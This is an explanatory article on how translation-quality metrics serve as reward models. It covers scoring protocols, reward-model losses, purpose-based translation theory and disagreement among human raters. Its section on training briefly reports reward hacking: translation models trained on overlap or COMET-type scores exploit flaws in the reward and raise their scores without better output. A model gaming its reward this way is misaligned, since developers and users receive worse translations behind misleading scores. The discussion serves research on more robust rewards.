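# Representing uncertainty and context-dependence in reward models for translation quality

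## How translation scores became training rewards

Researchers compare machine translation systems by scoring their output, and since the mid-2010s they have also used these scores for training. The system produces translations, a program scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the system towards output with higher scores. This is a form of reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward. A reward model is a learned function that computes the reward. For translation it usually returns one number, although competent readers disagree about how good a translation is, and a wording that suits a contract may be wrong for a subtitle. Research on uncertainty in reward models examines what that number leaves out, and whether training improves when the model represents that missing information.

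The source is the text to translate, and the translation is the system's output. A reference is a human translation of the source that evaluators compare with the system's translation. For the German source *Der Hund ist rausgerannt*, the reference might be "The dog ran outside."

### From word overlap to learned metrics

A metric is a program that scores a translation. The best known, BLEU, dates from 2002 and counts the short word sequences (n-grams) that a translation shares with the reference. It is fast and needs no training, but it ignores meaning. "The dog dashed out" and "The dog stayed inside" overlap equally with the reference above, since each shares only "the dog" with it, but the first is a fair translation and the second reverses what happened. This problem is general because a reference is only one correct translation of a source, and the full set is large and usually unknown,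 as Freitag, Foster and colleagues observed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

Learned metrics replace the counting with a neural network fitted to human scores. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) passes the source, the translation and the reference through a language model pretrained on many languages, which turns each text into a vector of numbers. Further layers compare the vectors and output a score. In a test on pairs of English-to-German translations that human raters had scored more than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale, BLEU picked the better translation in about 62% of pairs and the best version of COMET in about 71%. Some of COMET's misses may reflect errors in the human scores, which rested on few annotations per sentence. MetricX, a family of metrics from Google, takes the same approach with larger models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and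 colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, which puts a layer that outputs a score on top of the language model Gemma 3.

Quality estimation means scoring a translation without a reference, and it is less accurate than scoring with one. In *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard COMET model with and without references. Its correlation with human scores was 0.245 with references and 0.105 without, where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, a report on a competition between evaluation systems, Lavie et al. (2025) likewise found that metrics with references were better than large language models at scoring individual passages, though the language models did well at ranking whole translation systems.

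Quality estimation makes any text in the source language usable for training. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model on source text alone. Its reward adds checks on the output language and word alignment, because a policy can exploit flaws in a quality-estimation score. Some developers now score translations with a prompted language model. The primary metric in *Hy-MT3* (2026) is a language model that grades translations against a written rubric, with references for some test sets and without them for others.

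### How people score a translation

Learned metrics learn what counts as quality from human scores, so the way researchers collect those scores matters. In direct assessment (DA), a rater gives each translation one overall score, usually from 0 to 100. A rater might give 75 to "The dog walked outside" as a translation of *Der Hund ist rausgerannt*, but the score doesn't record the reason, which is that "walked" should be "ran".

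In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark the errors in a translation and give each one a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In the scheme that Freitag and colleagues proposed, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1, while a passage too garbled to analyse scores 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, typically a sentence or short paragraph, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems against the ability to tell systems apart, so the weight doesn't measure how much harm a major error does.

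*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods in a protocol called ESA. The annotator marks errors as minor or major, without categories, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100. On the slider, 33 is labelled "some meaning preserved" and 66 is labelled as most of the meaning preserved with few grammar mistakes. The tutorial for annotators uses the German sentence about the dog. The table shows the ESA scores prescribed in the tutorial and the MQM penalty that the same marks would produce.

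| Translation | Marked error | ESA score | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ran outside. | none | 100 | 0 |
| The dog walked outside. | "walked", minor | 80 | 1 |
| The dog stayed inside. | "stayed inside", major | 20 | 5 |
| The walked outside. | missing "dog", major | 5 | 5 |

"The dog stayed inside" and "The walked outside" receive the same penalty under MQM, but under ESA one scores four times as high as the other. The tutorial also includes a translation that annotators should score at about 70, based on naturalness, despite marking no errors. MQM penalties also grow with length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a flawed text doubles its penalty without changing its quality.

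These differences cause problems when researchers put the protocols on one scale. Züfle and colleagues convert MQM to the 100-point scale by subtracting the penalty from 100, which they call a rough alignment. "The dog stayed inside" would then score 95 under MQM but 20 under ESA. A network trained on human scores learns the protocol's conventions as well as the quality of the translations.

### Fitting a reward model to human judgements

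A metric becomes a reward model when developers use its score to train a model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that two research communities have been building the same kind of program under different names, with fewer than 10% of their citations going to each other's work. This separation leads researchers to overlook useful metrics. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small quality-estimation metric from 2022, on a set of hard translation pairs from a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, CometKiwi picked the better translation 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

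A little statistics makes the standard ways of fitting a reward model easier to follow. A probability distribution gives the possible values of a quantity and how likely each one is. Its mean is the average of those values, weighted by likelihood. Its variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose three raters give one translation scores of 80, 80 and 80, and another 60, 80 and 100. Both sets of scores have a mean of 80, but the first has a variance of 0 and the second has a variance of about 267.

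Regression fits the model directly to scores. Write $x$ for the source, $y$ for the translation, $s$ for the human score and $r_\psi(x,y)$ for the output of a reward model with adjustable parameters $\psi$. Given $K$ scored translations, training minimises the mean squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\psi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(s_k-r_\psi(x_k,y_k)\bigr)^2$$

COMET's regression models use this loss, as did Kreutzer (2020) in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis at Heidelberg University. Predicting the mean of the scores a translation would receive minimises squared error. That mean is 80 for both translations in the example above. The raters' disagreement about one of them affects the size of the error during training, but not the reward the model outputs.

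Raters can also compare two translations of the same source and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects such choices to scores. It sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ at

$$P_\psi(y_i\succ y_j\mid x)=\frac{\exp r_\psi(x,y_i)}{\exp r_\psi(x,y_i)+\exp r_\psi(x,y_j)}$$

Only the difference between the two rewards counts. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. If $q_k$ is the share of raters who preferred $y_i$ in the $k$-th pair, and $P_k$ is the model's probability for that preference, then, leaving ties aside, training minimises

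$$L_{\text{BT}}(\psi)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[q_k\log P_k+(1-q_k)\log(1-P_k)\bigr]$$

When seven of ten raters prefer $y_i$, the best-fitting lead is $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. A narrower majority produces a smaller lead, so disagreement does affect the reward. But the lead is the same whether all ten raters found the choice close or seven firmly preferred $y_i$ and three firmly preferred the alternative. In a small trial with TED talk translations, Kreutzer found that regression on ratings predicted quality better than the pairwise model did.

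### Training a translation system on the reward

The policy is the translation model being trained. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source $x$ and the words so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a translation $y$ gives the probability of the whole translation, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is the mean reward over the translations the policy would produce. There are too many of these to list, so the algorithm samples a few translations for each source, scores them, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the ones with above-average scores more likely.

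Around 2016, several groups used BLEU and similar overlap scores as rewards because ordinary training does not match how translation models are used or evaluated. During training, a model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it must continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Ordinary training also optimises the prediction of single words, while evaluators judge whole translations. According to Gehrmann, systems trained on overlap scores could produce clumsy text that scored well. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward through errors in the reward model without improving its output. Metrics that compare meaning made it less severe but did not end it. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training on COMET-type scores alone kept the reward high while BLEU fell rapidly.

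A common safeguard is to penalise the policy for moving away from the model as it stood before reinforcement. Training then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[r_\psi(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for a mean, and $\pi_0$ is the frozen earlier model, usually called the reference model, which is unrelated to reference translations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the mean of $\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr)$ over translations that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours translations that are unlikely under the earlier model. The penalty's strength is set by $\beta$. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a system for 1,600 languages that uses such a penalty.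 Its reward is half MetricX and half a score for overlap with a reference translation. The objective in Kreutzer's thesis was the expected reward alone.

If training could find the exact maximum, the resulting policy would give each translation a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\bigl(r_\psi(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$. Suppose the earlier model finds two equally good translations equally likely, but the reward model overrates one of them by 0.2. The overrated translation's share of their combined probability then rises from 50% to 55% if $\beta$ is 1, and to 88% if $\beta$ is 0.1.

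Large systems now often combine several rewards. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), from Google's translation team, lists five, which the training algorithm adds together: MetricX without references, a language model that marks MQM errors, a character-overlap score, a judge of naturalness and a general-purpose reward model. MetricX also helped to select the training data and was one of two automatic metrics in the evaluation, so the team's separate human evaluation is stronger evidence. Professional translators using MQM confirmed a gain over the original Gemma 3 model for most of ten language pairs. For the largest model, the penalty for English to Marathi fell from 4.7 to 3.1. For English to German, the MetricX score had improved from 1.63 to 1.19, but on another test set the translators rated the new and old models about the same, at 2.3 and 2.2. The penalty for Japanese to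 English rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the new model mistranslated names.

### Kreutzer's argument for modelling uncertainty

The closing chapter of Kreutzer's thesis names as a limitation how heavily training depends on the distribution of rewards. The translation models in her experiments were sensitive to the scale of the rewards, and they failed to improve when noise dominated, as it did with star ratings from eBay users. Kreutzer argues that noise-free rewards are unlikely outside simulation and that judging translation quality is in most cases "only vaguely defined and context-dependent", so future methods should "acknowledge and model this uncertainty in the reward signal".

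Researchers can test whether human ratings are noisy by asking people to rate the same translations twice, or by comparing raters with one another. In a simulation, a program computes the reward by comparing the translation with a reference, so the same translation always earns the same reward. Heidelberg University's *RL in NMT*, a blog post on reinforcement learning for translation, contrasts this with rewards from people, which are "complex and inconsistent signals". But a noise-free reward can still be wrong. For example, BLEU gives "The dog dashed out" and "The dog stayed inside" equal scores every time. A learned reward model with fixed parameters also normally gives the same translation the same score, so averaging over more runs does not remove its mistakes.

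The claim that translation quality is vague and depends on context is a conceptual premise. Repeated rating alone could not establish or refute it, because raters might agree perfectly while applying a standard that a different client would reject. Its support comes from reflecting on what people mean by a good translation, with help from cases such as the two sentences that MQM scores the same and ESA scores differently. Gehrmann similarly holds that no single objective number can represent the value of generated text. The field's main annual competition has moved in the same direction, with WMT (2026) giving primary place to systems that evaluate translation quality in context. Kreutzer sensibly qualifies the claim with "in most cases", since a wrong dosage in a medical leaflet is an error by almost any standard.

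The phrase "this uncertainty" covers two different situations. Noise suggests that a translation has a true score and that ratings differ from it by varying amounts. Vagueness suggests that there may be no single true score, and context-dependence suggests that there may be several, one for each use. A method designed for noise could average away a real difference between two audiences as if it were an error.

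Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on three further claims. First, the uncertainty must harm training, but random rating errors may largely cancel out if there is plenty of data. Second, developers must be able to estimate the uncertainty from data they can obtain. One score per translation doesn't directly show how much raters differ, and no model can recover the intended audience if its input contains no evidence of it. Third, saying that reward models "should" represent uncertainty implies that this is better than other remedies, such as more raters or clearer guidelines. Kreutzer discusses a simpler remedy in the same section, which is to use ratings to select good examples and then retrain by ordinary supervised learning. She thought this might be safer in practice than training on the ratings directly. A reward model that represents uncertainty has to work better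 than this to justify its extra complexity.

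## Why "a good translation" has no single standard

Kreutzer's phrase "only vaguely defined and context-dependent" covers several situations, which an example from *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026), a study of translation instructions across 50 languages, can illustrate. Without further guidance, a language model translated "I am glad that you agree" into French as *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*. When the prompt described a casual, sarcastic message between female friends, the same model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*.

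French speakers use *tu* for one person they know well, and *vous* for a stranger, a superior or any group of people. English "you" covers all of them. French adjectives also show gender, so a man writes *content* and a woman *contente*. The model's first version has both forms, and nothing in the English sentence shows which is right.

### Four reasons for doubt

A source is ambiguous when its words allow several readings and the situation makes one of them correct. For example, "you" can be *tu* or *vous* in French. *Tu* is right if the speaker is addressing her sister, but if she is addressing a committee it is a grammatical mistake and *vous* is right, whatever the client prefers. Anyone can settle the question by finding out who "you" refers to.

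Suppose a bank's chatbot sends the sentence to a customer who has accepted an offer. Everyone knows who "you" is, but the choice is still open because some companies address French customers as *tu* to sound friendly and others keep to *vous*. This is underspecification, meaning that nobody has stated the purpose, audience or tone of the translation. The answer depends on the bank's decision, which nobody can infer from the English sentence.

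Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary, for example between a minor error and a major one. Suppose the client has asked for *tu* between two friends, and the system writes *vous*. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit, 2013), an early description of MQM, defines a minor issue as one that affects neither meaning nor usability. A major issue affects meaning or usability but leaves the text usable. *Vous* keeps the statement intact but makes the speaker sound distant. The definition doesn't settle whether that changes the meaning, and neither would more facts about the two friends. Somebody has to draw the line, and its position affects the score. Lommel and colleagues weight major and minor errors 5 to 1 by default, but call the validity of these weights an unresolved issue. Freitag and colleagues later used the same ratio. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation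 and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) reports a ratio of 10 to 1 in guidelines from the Japan Translation Federation.

People can also disagree when they share a purpose and know all the facts. Two French speakers might both accept that the message should be casual and sarcastic. One likes *finalement* because it carries the sarcasm, while the other marks it as an addition because the English has no "in the end". They weigh tone against literal accuracy differently, so a third rater would produce a majority without showing that either was mistaken.

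Ambiguity calls for more context, underspecification for a question to the client, vagueness for a stipulated rule, and disagreement for a way of combining opinions or choosing whose opinion counts. Scores alone often can't show which remedy applies. If half the raters accept *vous* and half reject it, they may have imagined different listeners, assumed different house styles, or simply had different tastes.

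### Equivalence and purpose as standards

Translation scholars have long argued about what the standard should be. Eugene Nida's 1964 book *Toward a Science of Translating* is the classic statement of equivalence theory, which holds that a translation should reproduce the meaning and value of the source. Nida distinguished formal equivalence, which preserves the structure of the source, from dynamic equivalence, which aims for a similar response in the new readers. *Je suis contente que tu sois d'accord* is formally close to the English sentence, while *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement* gives up the structure to reproduce the sarcasm. In both cases, quality is how closely the translation matches the source.

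Automatic metrics follow this tradition. Kayano and Sugawara connect COMET with equivalence of meaning and BLEU with formal equivalence, because BLEU counts shared word sequences. The approach is practical in that an evaluator can check a date or a name against the source without knowing anything about the client.

The translation scholar Mary Snell-Hornby objected that equivalence is imprecise and wrongly implies that languages are symmetrical. French pronouns support her point. English "you" does not distinguish *tu* from *vous*, so a translator into French has to add information about the speakers' relationship, and a translator into English has to drop it. Formal and dynamic equivalence can also favour different translations, as they do with these pronouns, and the translator then needs another reason to choose one translation over the other.

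Skopos theory explains why a good translation has no single standard. Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer set it out in 1984, taking the name from the Greek word for purpose. They treated translation as an action with a communicative goal, so a translation is good if it achieves that goal for its readers. The same source can therefore have several correct translations. Kayano and Sugawara point out that a smooth, natural version could even count as an error if the client wants readers to notice the foreignness of the original. Christiane Nord developed the theory with the translation brief, a set of instructions that states the purpose, audience and conditions of the job.

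A translation can also match its source perfectly and still fail its readers. Lommel and colleagues describe an American manual that says an electrical ground wire is bare copper. An accurate German translation would be faultless under equivalence theory but false in Germany, where the wire has green and yellow insulation.

The main objection to skopos theory is that purpose alone could justify an unfaithful translation. A company that wants to attract investors might ask a translator to turn "we made a loss" into "we invested in growth", which could serve its purpose very well. Nord's answer is loyalty, the translator's responsibility to the author and the readers as well as to the client. It rules out any purpose that requires deceiving any of them. Loyalty differs from fidelity, which is a relation between texts. Subtitles can leave out much of the dialogue and still be loyal, because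 viewers expect cuts and the film-makers' intentions survive.

Loyalty limits the harm but is hard to score because it doesn't define how far a translator may depart from the source. *Agentic AI Translate* (2026), a paper on a prototype translation system, lists loyalty, skopos, equivalence and register among the terms precise enough to instruct a language model. That may work for register, but loyalty is meant to restrict what a client can ask for, and the client usually writes the instructions.

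### Whether accuracy has a minimum

Five specialists in translation quality could not agree on a definition, so *Defining Translation Quality* (Koby, Fields and colleagues, 2014) presents two. They report that they "strongly disagree" about which is better for the industry. Under the narrow definition, a high-quality translation transfers the whole message, including nuance and style, into correct language that usually reads like an original text. Under the broad definition, it is as accurate and fluent as its audience and purpose require, and it meets whatever else the client and provider have agreed on.

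The two views differ mainly on whether some requirements hold for every translation. Suppose a client wants a rough machine translation of a thousand documents to find the ten worth reading. On the broad view, unedited output can be a quality translation if it meets the specification. On the narrow view, machine output counts as translation only after enough editing to reach a minimum of accuracy and fluency.

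Supporters of a fixed minimum argue that clients who cannot read the target language often underestimate how rough such output is, then complain about a text that meets their own specification. Supporters of the broad view answer that requirements should be negotiated, perhaps starting from a default set. Koby and colleagues also note that the narrow definition could be a special case of the broad one, with several specifications fixed in advance. This narrows the dispute in practice, because both sides would demand full accuracy in a contract, though they would still score the thousand rough translations differently.

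### What a specification contains

MQM originally took the broad view in this debate. In the definition that Lommel and colleagues adopt, a quality translation "demonstrates required accuracy and fluency for the audience and purpose", complies with all other negotiated specifications, and takes account of end users' needs. They conclude that no single fixed metric can assess every translation, because it would apply the same standard to a novel and a weather bulletin. Under MQM, evaluators should choose error types to suit the job. An omission is normally an error in a full translation, but in subtitles it matters only if it makes the video hard to understand. A metric for service manuals can leave out style, while one for advertisements might give it a very high priority.

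Two international standards take a similar approach. ISO 17100, for translation services, requires a translation to suit the project's purpose and specifications. Drawing on it and on the Japanese guidelines, Kayano and Sugawara list parameters that include purpose, audience, style, register, subject field, deadline, cost, volume, glossaries, file format and the method of evaluating quality. *MQM-DQF* (2018), a tutorial from the Association for Machine Translation in the Americas (AMTA), points out that following ISO 17100 does not guarantee a good product, because the standard mainly regulates the process. ISO 5060, for translation evaluation, defines a translation error as a "failure to adhere to translation project specifications" and allows the weight of each error category to vary with the project.

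Kayano and Sugawara shorten the list of parameters that affect the text to eight, and treat purpose, audience and style as essential for every job. The table shows their examples for the English version of a Japanese company's annual report to investors.

| Parameter | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Attract foreign institutional investors |
| Audience | Investors who may not know Japanese corporate structures |
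| Style, register and tone | Moderately formal and confident |
| Terminology | Always translate 企業理念 as "Corporate Philosophy" |
| Domain and legal requirements | Use the terms of international accounting standards |
| Cultural adaptation | Replace *wa no seishin* with "a spirit of harmony and mutual respect" |
| Length and formatting | Fit the layout of the Japanese version |
| Local conventions | US spelling, amounts in "million yen" |

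Most research on machine translation uses MQM without such a list. The annual WMT competition, for example, tests general translation ability without specifying a purpose or audience for each text. Evaluators have to use their own standards, and researchers then train metrics on the resulting scores.

### Investor texts from 33 Japanese companies

Kayano and Sugawara tested translation and evaluation when both are guided by a specification. They took the statement of corporate philosophy from the reports of 33 listed companies, one for each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The texts averaged 610 Japanese characters. Each had five English versions: the company's official translation, a Google Translate version, a ChatGPT translation from a minimal prompt, a ChatGPT translation from a prompt that included the specification, and a revision of the Google version by ChatGPT, which was again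 given the specification. Twenty companies replied when asked how they had produced their official translation, and 15 of them had used only human translators.

Two bilingual professionals counted errors with the specification in front of them. Each accuracy error lowered the score by 0.7 points, each error of grammar or other linguistic convention by 0.8, and each style error by 1.5. Eighteen native English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, ranked the five versions by overall appeal. They had the specification but not the Japanese source. COMETKiwi, the quality-estimation metric that Gehrmann tested, scored each version from 0 to 1.

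| English version | Errors, evaluator 1 (lower is better) | Errors, evaluator 2 (lower is better) | Place in readers' average ranking | COMETKiwi (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT revision with specification | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1st | 0.810 |
| ChatGPT with specification | 0.70 | 1.29 | 2nd | 0.821 |
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 1.04 | 1.28 | 3rd | between 0.783 and 0.830 |
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 | 5th | 0.830 |
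| Official translation | most errors | most errors | 4th | 0.783 |

COMETKiwi gave its highest score to Google Translate, which readers ranked last. But the metric and the professionals both put the official translations at the bottom. Google's lead over the ChatGPT revision was only 0.02, while scores within each type of translation had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04.

The rankings differ partly because COMETKiwi does not receive the specification, so it could not account for appeal to investors, which the human evaluators were told to consider. Kayano and Sugawara suggest that it gives higher scores to literal translations. The airline ANA's statement, for example, opens with *waku waku*, a Japanese expression for excitement. Google's version begins "'Excitement' is the energy that moves people", which follows the Japanese closely. The official version keeps the Japanese word and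 adds that it is "Japanese for the joy and excitement of discovering the unknown". The explanation may help a foreign investor, but nothing in the source corresponds to it, so it may lower COMETKiwi's score.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Rescoring the official versions without the added explanations would have done so. Some of the difference also arises because the readers could not see the Japanese text and so could not penalise a translation for departing from it, whereas COMETKiwi scores a translation against its source. The professionals could see both languages, but their weights made one style error count for more than two accuracy errors.

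The low position of the official versions is weaker evidence for the value of specifications than it seems, because the companies' translators may have worked to different instructions from the ones the evaluators used. Some official versions also contained plain grammatical errors, and Kayano and Sugawara suggest that the translators' skill may explain the low ratings better than a missing specification. The two direct ChatGPT translations give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the prompt. With the specification, the first evaluator's error score fell from 1.04 to 0.70, but the second evaluator's hardly changed, from 1.28 to 1.29. Readers preferred the version with the specification, but the effect was small, and the significance test treated 594 rankings from only 18 people as independent. ChatGPT achieved most of its improvement over Google Translate with the minimal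 prompt.

### When the surrounding text changes the answer

A specification describes the whole job, but some choices depend on nearby sentences. In a short passage from *Discourse Dependency* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a man called John arrives, the manager greets him, John smiles, and the last sentence is "She offered him coffee". A translator needs the earlier sentence about the manager to know who "she" is. A translator working into French also needs the last sentence to choose between *la directrice* and *le directeur*, because only that sentence shows that the manager is a woman.

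The same study measured how far back a reader must look to identify the people, places and organisations in each segment. Raters compared English-to-Korean translations revised by professionals with ones revised by language models that could see the five preceding segments. When a segment depended on text at least 15 sentences back, raters preferred the human revision by 0.35 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and ranked it higher in 60% of cases. For other segments, the gap was 0.05 and not statistically significant. XCOMET, a learned metric, showed no significant difference on the segments that depended on distant text. Literary texts have the longest dependencies, so some of the human advantage may come from literary style rather than distance.

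Raters can also miss inconsistent names when they judge sentences one at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators judging accuracy showed no significant preference between human and machine translations of single sentences, but they preferred the human versions of whole documents. One machine-translated article used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" for the same thing. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), a system translating a Chinese news article gave a festival two different names in consecutive sentences. A rater who saw only the sentence with "2016 Python Cultural Festival" would have found that name hard to fault.

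Consistency errors depend on the translator's earlier choices as well as on the source. If a client would accept either *tu* or *vous*, the translator can start a conversation with either one, but switching later without a reason is a mistake, even if each line would be fine on its own.

Human scores can miss such mistakes. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) assembled incoherent Korean documents by taking segments from different translation systems. Professional translators scored these and ordinary documents segment by segment with ESA. The incoherent documents averaged 86.9 out of 100 and the coherent ones 86.1, well within the 3-point margin the researchers had set for equivalence. But when three raters saw matched passages and had to pick the one by a single consistent translator, they chose the coherent passage 87.3% of the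 time. The experiment covered only one language pair, but if the result holds more widely, a reward model trained on such scores would receive little information about consistency, even with the whole document as input.

### How much vagueness a full specification removes

The instruction to write a casual, sarcastic message between female friends settles the French pronoun and the gender of the adjective, but not how sarcastic the message should be or whether *finalement* goes too far. Specifications also contain vague terms, such as "moderately formal" in the investor example. They remove most doubt when someone can list the acceptable answers in advance. For example, anyone can check whether a report uses "Corporate Philosophy", but two careful readers may disagree about whether it sounds confident.

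Requirements can also conflict. Kayano and Sugawara's practical guide says that key terms may need explanatory phrasing for foreign investors, but it also recommends telling the language model not to add information absent from the source. The explanation of *waku waku* follows the first recommendation and arguably breaks the second. AAMT's *翻訳品質の自動評価は何を評価対象としているのか？* (2026), a set of slides on what automatic evaluation evaluates, lists as an open problem how to distinguish changes that serve the translation's purpose from changes that would be errors whatever the purpose.

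Kayano and Sugawara argue that specifications make evaluation less subjective, and they cite earlier research in which clear criteria and context improved agreement. Their experiment can't show how large this effect is, because every evaluator had the specification. Even with the specification, the two professionals gave the same set of ChatGPT translations average error scores of 0.70 and 1.29. The same evaluator sometimes marked an expression as an error in one translation but not in another.

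Numerical weights can turn a specification into an exact score, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice depends on what the client values. Suppose one translation has a single style error and another has two accuracy errors. Under the investor weights, the first scores 1.5 and the second 1.4, so the second is slightly better. The guide's example for a revenue forecast sets style at 0.5 and accuracy at 1.0. The scores then become 0.5 and 2.0, so the first translation is much better.

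Koby and colleagues observe that clients often don't know what their specifications should be. Even those who have agreed that style is unimportant frequently change their minds when they receive the translation.

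## Why human judgements of the same translation differ

Raters can score the same translation differently even with clear instructions, as the two professionals did with the investor texts. The claim that noise-free rewards are unlikely depends on how large such differences are, where they come from and whether better methods could remove them. Kreutzer left open how much of the variance in quality judgements is "inherent in the task definition".

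### The parts of a rating

A simple statistical model splits a rating into four parts. Let $s_{ijm}$ be the score that rater $j$ gives translation $i$ on occasion $m$:

$$s_{ijm}=\mu_i+b_j+d_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijm}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the translation's true quality, assuming for now that it has one. The rater's bias, $b_j$, is how strict or lenient they are in general. The term $d_{ij}$ is the rater's lasting reaction to this particular translation, and $\varepsilon_{ijm}$ is random error, such as from a lapse of attention. If a translation deserves 80, a strict rater who takes 8 points off everything, dislikes one idiom in this text (minus 5) and happens to overlook a small error (plus 3) gives it 70.

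The last two terms vary widely for difficult translations, because raters react to such translations differently and less consistently. If a difficult text lowered every rater's score by the same amount, it would be impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether the low scores came from difficulty or poor quality.

Bias appears as a difference between raters' averages. For *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) divided a Chinese-to-English task about evenly among eight professional translators, who marked an average of 2,936 errors each (standard deviation 1,021). Some of that spread reflects the different documents they received.

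Ratings vary partly by chance, so the same person may score the same translation differently the second time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score some English-to-Japanese translations twice with ESA. Two scores from the same rater differed by 5.9 points on average, and scores from two different raters by 15.9. If both kinds of difference follow a bell curve centred on zero, chance accounts for about 14% of the variance in the differences between raters, since $(5.9/15.9)^2\approx0.14$. In the team's larger trial, which used different raters and a revised protocol, the same calculation gives between 20% and 55%, depending on how many translations raters saw at once. Raters may have remembered their first scores, which would make chance look smaller than it is.

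Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between scores that different raters gave the same translation. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between scores drawn at random from the whole data set. The coefficient is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance. By convention, researchers draw conclusions, even tentative ones, only when it is above 0.667.

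Under the model above, alpha is roughly the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true quality, so it depends on the translations as well as the raters. If the other three terms have a combined variance of 100, alpha is 0.75 when true quality has a variance of 300, but 0.33 when it has a variance of 50. As translation systems improve and their outputs become more alike, alpha can fall even if raters are as careful as before.

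Subtracting each rater's average score removes that rater's general tendency to score high or low. When Kreutzer did this with students' ratings on a five-point scale, alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, rose only from 0.23 to 0.28, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

### How far professional translators agree

Song and colleagues compared three ways of judging news translations from WMT's 2023 competition. Raters marked MQM errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two. The same three raters judged each text in all three settings. For each pair of translations, the researchers recorded each rater's preference, or a tie, and calculated alpha from these outcomes.

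| Language pair | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.2178 | 0.2510 | 0.2380 |
| English to German | 0.2345 | 0.3594 | 0.2402 |

Marking translations side by side mainly made raters more consistent with themselves. When a rater marked an error in wording that two Chinese-to-English translations shared, they marked the same words in both only 26.8% of the time under ordinary MQM, but 67.5% of the time side by side. Agreement between raters rose much less, which suggests that many of the differences between them were lasting.

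The alphas are low partly because Song and colleagues deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Agreement was also lower on longer segments. In the side-by-side setting, alpha was 0.32 for the shortest third of the Chinese-to-English segments and 0.17 for the longest. The comparison is also weaker because the team collected the ordinary MQM annotations a year before the others and excluded one Chinese-to-English rater who marked far more errors than the rest, which left 220 of 377 segments.

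Despite the disagreement, each pair of Chinese-to-English systems ranked in the same order in all three settings. Averaging over hundreds of segments can produce a stable ranking of systems, but a reward model has to score individual translations.

Raters also change their minds when they look again. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators revised finished MQM annotations that came from themselves, another rater or an automatic system, without knowing which. The table gives the Chinese-to-English figure first and the English-to-German second. Additions are percentages of the original number of errors.

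| Source of the first annotations | Errors kept unchanged | New errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater | 81.3%, 83.4% | 30.1%, 41.0% |
| Another rater | 61.9%, 67.3% | 59.2%, 54.6% |
| Automatic system | 48.0%, 47.5% | 173.8%, 202.1% |

On review, raters kept about four-fifths of the errors they had marked themselves and about two-thirds of those marked by someone else. They also found many errors they had missed the first time. The simple model assumes that random error is equally likely to raise or lower a score, but missing an error always raises it. The average score from several raters who each miss errors is therefore still too high.

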